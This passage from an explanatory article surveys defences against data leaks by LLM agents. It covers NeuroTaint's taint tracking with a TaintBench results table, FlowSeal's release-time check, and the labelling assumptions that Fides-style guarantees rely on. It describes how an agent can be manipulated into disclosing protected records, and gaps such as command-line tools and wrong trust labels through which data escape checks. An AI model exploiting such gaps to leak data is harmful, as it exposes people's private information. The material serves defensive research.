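If it finds nothing, it checks whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source in the record with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have sent the email. This resembles the earlier test of rerunning an episode with a different door code, except that the language model predicts the outcome, so the agent isn't rerun.

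Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data are supposed to flow from a source to a sensitive action. The other half include hard negatives, such as reports that cover the same topic as the source but don't draw on it. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. A baseline modelled on Fides found 54.0%, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct. The table shows the share of flows each system found, by the evidence needed to find them.

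| Evidence | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | Fides baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 | 100% | 60.0% |
| Copied text | 45 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Reworded content | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| A fragment of a long source | 15 | 100% | 40.0% |
| Effect on a decision only | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

The comparison is less damaging to Fides than it looks. Fides is meant to block forbidden tool calls, so it can reasonably treat a possible flow as a real one. The baseline also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it didn't work properly there.

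Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved content that agents had reworded several times or retrieved from memory. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the intended flows. Opus may have refused to carry out many of them, and TaintBench counts a flow that never happened as a miss, so the figure doesn't show how well NeuroTaint works on stronger agents.

NeuroTaint took about a quarter of a second to audit each recorded run, so a company could audit everything its agents do. But it only detects that data moved. Someone still has to decide whether the transfer was allowed, and by then the recipient already has the data.

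### A check before anything leaves

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which checks data at the moment of release. FlowSeal is designed to address a weakness in defences that rely on an agent's own judgement. The person asking for data controls much of the conversation that the agent uses to decide whether to disclose it. If the agent doesn't realise that it is disclosing anything, it won't apply its privacy instructions.

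FlowSeal therefore puts the check in software between the agent and its tools:

1. Each sensitive record has a label naming its owner, which comes from where the record was stored and not from the agent's opinion of it.
2. The agent gets help with recognising protected records and asking their owners for consent.
3. Whether or not the agent uses this help, the software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It works out who could read the destination and which protected records might be involved.
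4. If it needs to know whether the text reveals one of those records, it calls a separate language model. This model doesn't see the conversation, and its only job is to compare the records with the text.

The comparison is easier than the one the RECONS filter makes, because FlowSeal has already identified which records to look for. A model still makes the comparison, however, and an error can release the data. In tests with eight kinds of attack, 0% to 3.3% of protected items leaked. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate was zero with FlowSeal and 34.7% with an existing defence.

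FlowSeal is better at preventing leaks, but agents completed slightly more work with the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences, partly because recent models resist it better, but a company whose agents read email from strangers still needs protection against it.

### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees all depend on the initial labels. By default, Fides labels the user's messages as trusted and public. If the payroll manager types into a chat that Dana's pay is going up to 58,000, Fides would let Charlie send that to anyone. Microsoft's researchers took an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. That is a sensible guess, but it will be wrong if people have since shared the email more widely. For the AgentDojo tests, they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were certain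 to cover the attacks. A company labelling its own data, however, doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write.

The software also has to cover every route by which data can leave. Fides requires a specification of which stored data each tool may read and change, which is easy to write for a tool that sends email. But a command line can do almost anything, and the coding agents that published their screenshots used one. To be safe, the software would have to treat the command line's output as if it came from every file the command line can read, and labels would soon block useful work again. By default, Fides also doesn't check what is sent to the language model, so if another company runs the model, that company receives whatever is in the context.

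Systems differ in who can authorize declassification. Fides's email policy treats a trusted request as permission to release data, but "trusted" only means that no outsider's text influenced the request. The policy would therefore let a junior member of the payroll team email salaries to a recruiter, even if that person was only allowed to read them. FlowSeal asks the data's owner for consent, which fits better with the principle that whoever set a restriction should approve any exception. In SPA, whoever configures the tools decides in advance, so a single wrong setting can release data in every later session.

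Labels are hardest to maintain when data go to another organisation's agent. Suppose the payroll team hires an outside accountant whose agent is allowed to read the salaries. Charlie's software can attach a "payroll team only" label to the file, but the accountant's software can't interpret it unless the two organisations have agreed on what their labels mean. Even then, the accountant's software has to enforce the label on every copy, summary and stored note, and the payroll team can't verify from outside that it does.

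Lampson's rule for confined programs also applies here, so Charlie should send the salaries only to an agent that the company trusts or can confine. The company can't confine software that runs on someone else's computers. For a check on an outgoing message, the safest list of readers for the accountant's agent is therefore everyone that agent could pass the data to, which may be many more people than the accountant's staff.
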